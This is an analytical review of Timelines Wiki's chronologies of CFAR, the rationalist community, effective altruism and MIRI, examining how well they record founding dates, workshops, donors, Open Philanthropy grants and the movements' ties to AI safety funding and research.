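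Sources disagree about the age of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) because its legal entity was formed in 2011 but took its name in 2012, much as with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Cause IQ's *Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, a profile on a website about nonprofits, gives 2011, while CFAR's own *Official Records* gives 2012.

The CFAR page dates the US tax authority's approval of the foundation as a charity to July 26, 2011, eight days after the date on its articles of incorporation. This looks doubtful because approval normally takes much longer. Approval usually applies retroactively from the date of incorporation, so July 26 is probably the date of incorporation. The rationalist community page lists only the filing of paperwork between July 18 and 26.

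The page also has no row on the founders, though its list of gaps includes Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Yudkowsky as possible additions. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists Galef, Critch, Salamon and Valentine Smith as the founders.

### Workshops and summer camps

CFAR mainly ran workshops lasting several days. It grew out of "minicamps", the first of which ran from May 28 to June 4, 2011. The rationalist community page dates the same event only to "summer". The CFAR page records seven main workshops in 2013, nine in 2014, four in 2015 and eight in 2017. It has no count for 2016, because CFAR seems not to have published a review that year.

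The page also includes an estimate of the total number of workshops. CFAR's website claimed 909 alumni in July 2017, which implies about 28 workshops at 32 people each, or about 36 at 25 people each. The yearly counts add up to 26 by that point, including the six regular workshops held in the first half of 2017. That leaves between two and ten workshops for 2012 and 2016 combined, which is plausible.

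Stafforini's catalogue includes an AI-generated abstract of Rice's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* (2017) that misreports this. According to the abstract, the number of alumni passed 900 "by the end of 2022", and its total for Open Philanthropy's grants is less than a third of the sum of the rows.

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a camp for high school students. The first was at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2012, and the page has a row for every summer until 2019. In most of these rows, a camp "takes place", but the cited source is an announcement, a flyer or a copy of the camp's website from before it started. Only the 2013 row cites a page archived afterwards. The other sources show only that CFAR planned the camps, though there is no particular reason to doubt that they happened.

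CFAR also studied people who attended its workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. The row for this study has a question mark after the year and gives no results. This is a serious omission because CFAR claims to improve people's reasoning, and readers will want to know whether the workshops worked.

### Leadership, a venue and a public apology

Galef stepped down as president at the end of 2016. Salamon replaced her, and Pete Michaud took over Salamon's job as executive director. In February 2018 Timothy Telleen-Lawton succeeded Michaud, who became an adviser. CFAR announced the same month that it had acquired a permanent venue.

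In the row on the venue, CFAR "will have" possession in June or July 2018 and "will begin hosting workshops there". A diff (a stored comparison of two versions of a page) on Timelines Wiki shows the same wording in early 2018, next to a row in which that summer's SPARC "is planned to take place". Another diff shows that an editor added rows for 2018 and 2019 in September 2019. The editors extended the page without checking whether the predicted events had happened, and neither prediction has changed since.

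The page also covers events that were embarrassing for CFAR, with links to CFAR's statements. In September 2018 CFAR disbanded a council that handled disputes among its alumni, because the council had made poor decisions about allegations of sexual harassment against a member of the community. CFAR apologized and in March 2019 published an account of its mistakes. It also skipped its 2018 fundraiser, which left it short of money the next year.

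### After the last rows

The pandemic stopped CFAR's in-person workshops in 2020. That June, an instructor described the staff as on sabbatical, reading and considering what to do next. By September, CFAR was trying out individual coaching.

LessWrong recovered after the relaunch. In 2021, its team became Lightcone Infrastructure, which still runs the site and also works on other projects for the rationalist community.

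CFAR's accounts are now hard to compare with the chronology. Its fundraiser in the winter of 2019–20 brought in $225,552. For 2023, ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality* lists revenue of $9.09 million and assets of $28 million. But according to Cause IQ, CFAR's filings include the "Lightcone project", so the 2023 figures don't measure its workshop business alone. Neither chronology has a row for Lightcone.

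## Which links to AI safety the pages document

Two rows on Timelines Wiki's effective altruism page list "Artificial intelligence" as their cause area. One covers the founding of MIRI in 2000, and the other covers *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the dangers of AI far more capable than people. At least six more rows concern AI or humanity's long-term future, including one on Bostrom's 2015 TED talk, "What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?"

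Only seven of the page's 75 or so rows have a cause area label: four for global health, two for AI and one for animal welfare. Even the rows on wild animal suffering have none, so the missing labels don't mean that Rice played down AI.

Thin descriptions obscure more of the links to AI safety than missing labels do. The row on the Future of Humanity Institute gives only its founder, Bostrom, and the year 2005, and the row on the Future of Life Institute gives only March 2014. A newcomer wouldn't learn that both organizations took up risks from AI unless they noticed the title of a magazine article, "The Doomsday Invention", in a footnote.

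The conference rows also leave out links to AI safety. Rice gives only the name and dates of the 2013 Effective Altruism Summit. According to a history on the EA Forum, staff from MIRI and CFAR attended alongside staff from GiveWell and 80,000 Hours. The keynote speakers included Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, two investors who were among MIRI's main donors. Rice names Thiel as a speaker at the 2014 summit but doesn't mention that he donated to MIRI.

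### Ideas and their critics

The earliest idea on the effective altruism page that bears on AI safety is in Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". "Astronomical Waste" argues that delays in settling space mean the loss of an enormous number of potential lives, but that even a small cut in the risk of extinction would be worth far more than any gain in speed. This is a reason to care about AI risk, though the paper is not about AI. Another paper Bostrom published that year is about AI, and it introduced the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that pursues a trivial goal to humanity's detriment. That paper has a row in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* but not on the effective altruism page.

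Rice adds that the argument in "Astronomical Waste" "would become influential" among effective altruists. He is probably right, but he gives no footnote. According to the EA Forum's history, two later works drew many effective altruists to new causes, with Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis interesting them in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a priority, and *Superintelligence* interesting them in AI safety. This account at least comes from within the movement, though it is a recollection rather than a measurement. Beckstead was already involved in the movement before 2013, as he had voted on the Centre for Effective Altruism's name in 2011.

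In November and December 2008, before LessWrong launched, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated on Overcoming Bias whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, and Hanson expected slower progress spread across many projects. Timelines Wiki's rationalist community page covers the debate in two sentences, which give the names and dates but neither position. The same two sentences appear on the MIRI page.

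Rice chose three posts as examples of dissent, all published by Peter Hurford on LessWrong in July and August 2013. The row describes them as sceptical of work on existential risk and the far future. It doesn't name MIRI, although the second post is called "How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?" The third is called "Where I've Changed My Mind on My Approach to Speculative Causes", so Hurford had evidently revised part of his view within two months, which is hard to guess from the row.

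Both movements' pages omit a more consequential critic, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell. In May 2012, he explained on LessWrong why GiveWell didn't plan to recommend MIRI. Yudkowsky counted the post as the second attempt at informed criticism of MIRI, after the Hanson debate. Rice quotes Yudkowsky's comment in a footnote to the row on the debate, but he gave Karnofsky's post a row only in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

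That page traces the argument over nearly three years. Karnofsky talked with MIRI's staff in February 2011 and corresponded with Tallinn about its work that May and June. He met MIRI again in October 2013 and January 2014. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on the first call with Tallinn and at the 2013 meeting. These rows are better evidence of a link than two publication dates a year apart, because they record people discussing AI safety with each other. They also show that an early critic of MIRI within effective altruism helped lead the organization that became one of MIRI's largest funders.

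### Donors and recruits

In April 2003, years before he had a blog, Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that MIRI needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. The book "presumably" became the Sequences, according to Timelines Wiki's MIRI page. The page also quotes MIRI's review of 2009, in which MIRI called LessWrong "a key venue" for recruitment and said that many of its visiting fellows had first found MIRI there. MIRI gave no figures and had an interest in praising its own project, but it was well placed to know how its fellows had found it.

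The rationalist community page has a row on *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, which "would become the initial contact with MIRI of several larger donors". The row's source, MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), reports that Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, asked nearly everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across the organization. Of the roughly 35 who replied, four named the Harry Potter story and 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong.

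Rice quotes this passage in his footnote but replaces the sentence about the 21 with an ellipsis. The cut makes sense in a row about the story, but no other row uses the survey, so the page covers the smaller route to MIRI and omits one that brought in five times as many of these donors.

Nearly all the donors said they gave partly because they thought MIRI's mission highly important, and about half mentioned its new technical research. These reasons are separate from how they first encountered MIRI. An anonymous donor in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014) did connect first contact with the decision to give, which depended heavily on MIRI's relationship with LessWrong. The donor read MIRI's papers mostly as a check afterwards. MIRI chose to publish this story, so it may not be typical.

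The survey also counts donors rather than dollars. The blogs brought MIRI most of its larger donors, but not necessarily most of its money. MIRI raised about $1.66 million between March 2013 and February 2014, and $875,000 of that came from three people: Thiel, Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, who made his money in cryptocurrency. Thiel started matching donations to MIRI in December 2005, before either blog existed.

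MIRI had found it very difficult to win new donors who didn't already know the ideas of effective altruism, rationality or existential risk. It planned to keep directing new contacts to those circles first, usually without pressing them for money. The link between the movements and AI safety was partly a fundraising strategy, but no row on either movement's page makes this clear.

The evidence on staff is weaker. CFAR ran the MIRI Summer Fellows programme from July 7 to 26, 2015, and Timelines Wiki's CFAR page describes it as "apparently" fairly successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. The source is Open Philanthropy's explanation of a grant to CFAR, which gives this only as the grantmaker's understanding and doesn't name or count the recruits. The same passage expresses doubts about CFAR's management and calls its improvements over the previous two years limited, with the fellows programme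 as a possible exception. The CFAR page includes these doubts only in the row's footnote.

The MIRI page has an event type, "Influence", for such links, but its four rows vary in how strongly they show influence. One quotes a statement that the Singularity Summit, MIRI's annual conference until 2012, played "a key causal role" in getting the physicist Max Tegmark interested and in the creation of the Future of Life Institute. Another says that MIRI contributed substantially to the publication of *Superintelligence*. A third records the publication of Yudkowsky's collected essays, which is output rather than influence.

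### CFAR's "new focus"

In December 2016, Anna Salamon published two posts on LessWrong about CFAR's new focus on AI safety. The CFAR page covers both in one row, without explaining what would change. The rationalist community page omits them, although its timeline runs for another ten months.

The focus was less new than the wording suggests. The first row on the CFAR page quotes a *New York Times* article from earlier in 2016. According to the article, Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered in 2011 to find a way around this. The next row gives some of the evidence for this earlier focus only in its footnote. The row calls the first minicamp "a rationality minicamp", but the footnote includes the full title Salamon had announced, "Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk".

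The change in 2016 was probably in how openly CFAR put AI first. The title of Salamon's second post refers to the good things people had wanted from "cause neutrality", the idea that CFAR wouldn't favour one cause over others. On December 10, between the two posts, she wrote that Julia Galef would start a small project that would "not have opinions on AI".

Galef left her position as president soon afterwards. She said she was working on a project to help decision-makers improve the accuracy of their models. The dates and Salamon's remark are consistent with a link between her departure and AI, but the page has no statement from Galef making that link.

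In later rows, CFAR and MIRI work together more directly. In February 2018 they held the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshop, which combined material like CFAR's with discussion of forecasting and technical problems in AI safety. Seven more followed that year. In October 2018 the team that had rebuilt LessWrong, with help from MIRI, officially launched the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. The forum may be the most concrete thing the rationalist community built for the field, but the page on that community ends a year too early to include it.

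### What the grants paid for

The first AI safety grant on the CFAR page came from the Future of Life Institute, which recommended $111,757 in July 2015 for a workshop for 45 promising AI students and paid the money that September. The workshop was separate from the Summer Fellows programme, although the row includes a note suggesting they might be the same. Future of Life Institute's *Specialized rationality skills for the AI research community* (2023), the public record of the grant, lists the workshop as planned for 2016, after the 2015 Summer Fellows programme had ended.

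Open Philanthropy, which began as GiveWell Labs, gave CFAR far more. The page has five of its grants from 2016 to early 2018:

| Date | Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | SPARC, the summer camp for high school students | $304,000 |
| July 2016 | General support | $1,035,000 |
| May 2017 | A similar summer camp in Europe | $340,000 |
| January 2018 | SPARC and related activities | $560,000 |
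| January 2018 | General support | $1,000,000 |

The five grants total $3,239,000, but not all of it should be counted as spending on AI safety. The camps account for $1,204,000. The other $2,035,000 was for CFAR's work as a whole, and the July 2016 grant came five months before Salamon announced the new focus. There is more reason to count the January 2018 grant for general support, though its row gives no breakdown. A sixth grant, of $375,000 in February 2020, was an "exit grant" to cover about a year's costs. The six grants add up to $3,614,000, which agrees with the EA Forum's figure of over $3.5 million by June 2022.

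Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI are much easier to classify, since MIRI works on AI safety. The first, in August 2016, was for $500,000. MIRI (2016) called it its largest grant to date and its second-largest single contribution. The largest contribution was probably McCaleb's cryptocurrency donation, which MIRI valued at $525,000 and the wiki lists as $500,000.

The row on this grant is among the best on the rationalist community page because it quotes the funder's "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, though it doesn't explain them. Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it organized a review of five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best. Open Philanthropy (2017) later said it had not granted more in 2016 because it was unconvinced that MIRI's approach was valuable compared with other research on AI safety, and because it had difficulty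 judging the work's technical quality.

The 2017 grant was for $3.75 million over three years. According to the MIRI page, one reason was a "very positive" review of a MIRI paper by a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding. Another was that Open Philanthropy had by then funded more groups in the field, so a grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Open Philanthropy made two more grants to MIRI, of $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set both amounts, and at about the same times decided on grants to 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

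The MIRI page lists a total of about $14.1 million from Open Philanthropy and its co-funder. The rationalist community page lists only the first $500,000, and the effective altruism page lists none of it.

The MIRI page also records that Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 to become a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, 15 months before the first grant. No row shows that he took part in the decision, though the timing could look suspicious. The funder's own reasons are on record.

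### Work outside the two movements

Most of Open Philanthropy's money for AI safety went to recipients other than MIRI, although MIRI is prominent on the two movements' pages. Those pages omit two large grants that Timelines Wiki's AI safety page lists: $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, eight times MIRI's grant that year, and $55 million in 2019 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group.

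The pages also leave out most academic research. CFAR's grant from the Future of Life Institute was one of 37 chosen from nearly 300 applications, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. The winners included teams at the University of California, Berkeley, and Oxford University developing ways for AI systems to learn what people want by watching their behaviour.

The AI safety page goes back much further. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about the moral and technical consequences of automation. In 1965 I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". The journalist Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term "machine ethics" in 1987, and researchers held a symposium on the subject in 2005.

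These rows help check claims of influence. In 2013 the LessWrong writer Jonah Sinick pointed out that Wiener's concerns resembled Yudkowsky's, but the resemblance doesn't show that Yudkowsky got his from Wiener. The row on the legal scholar Richard Posner illustrates this. Posner discussed the risks of advanced AI in a 2004 book, and MIRI itself later judged that his analysis seemed independent of the tradition of Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

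According to the MIRI page, the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, was the first to mention "Friendly AI" and cite Yudkowsky. This citation is stronger evidence, because it shows that his ideas had reached academic computer science by then. Wiener's ideas also reached the field, and in 2016 Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe credited him with having stated the central problem clearly in 1960.

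Even the AI safety page isn't neutral between these histories. Its inclusion criteria cover most of Open Philanthropy's grants in the field, with no similar rule for government or company spending. For the years since 2000, the editors were also more selective about commentary, favouring pieces that were notable or that changed the discussion "in specific communities".

One major link is too recent to appear on the effective altruism page, whose rows on 80,000 Hours don't mention AI. According to the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours strongly emphasized earning to give in its early years, then shifted from around 2015 towards careers in research, advocacy and policy. In 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.
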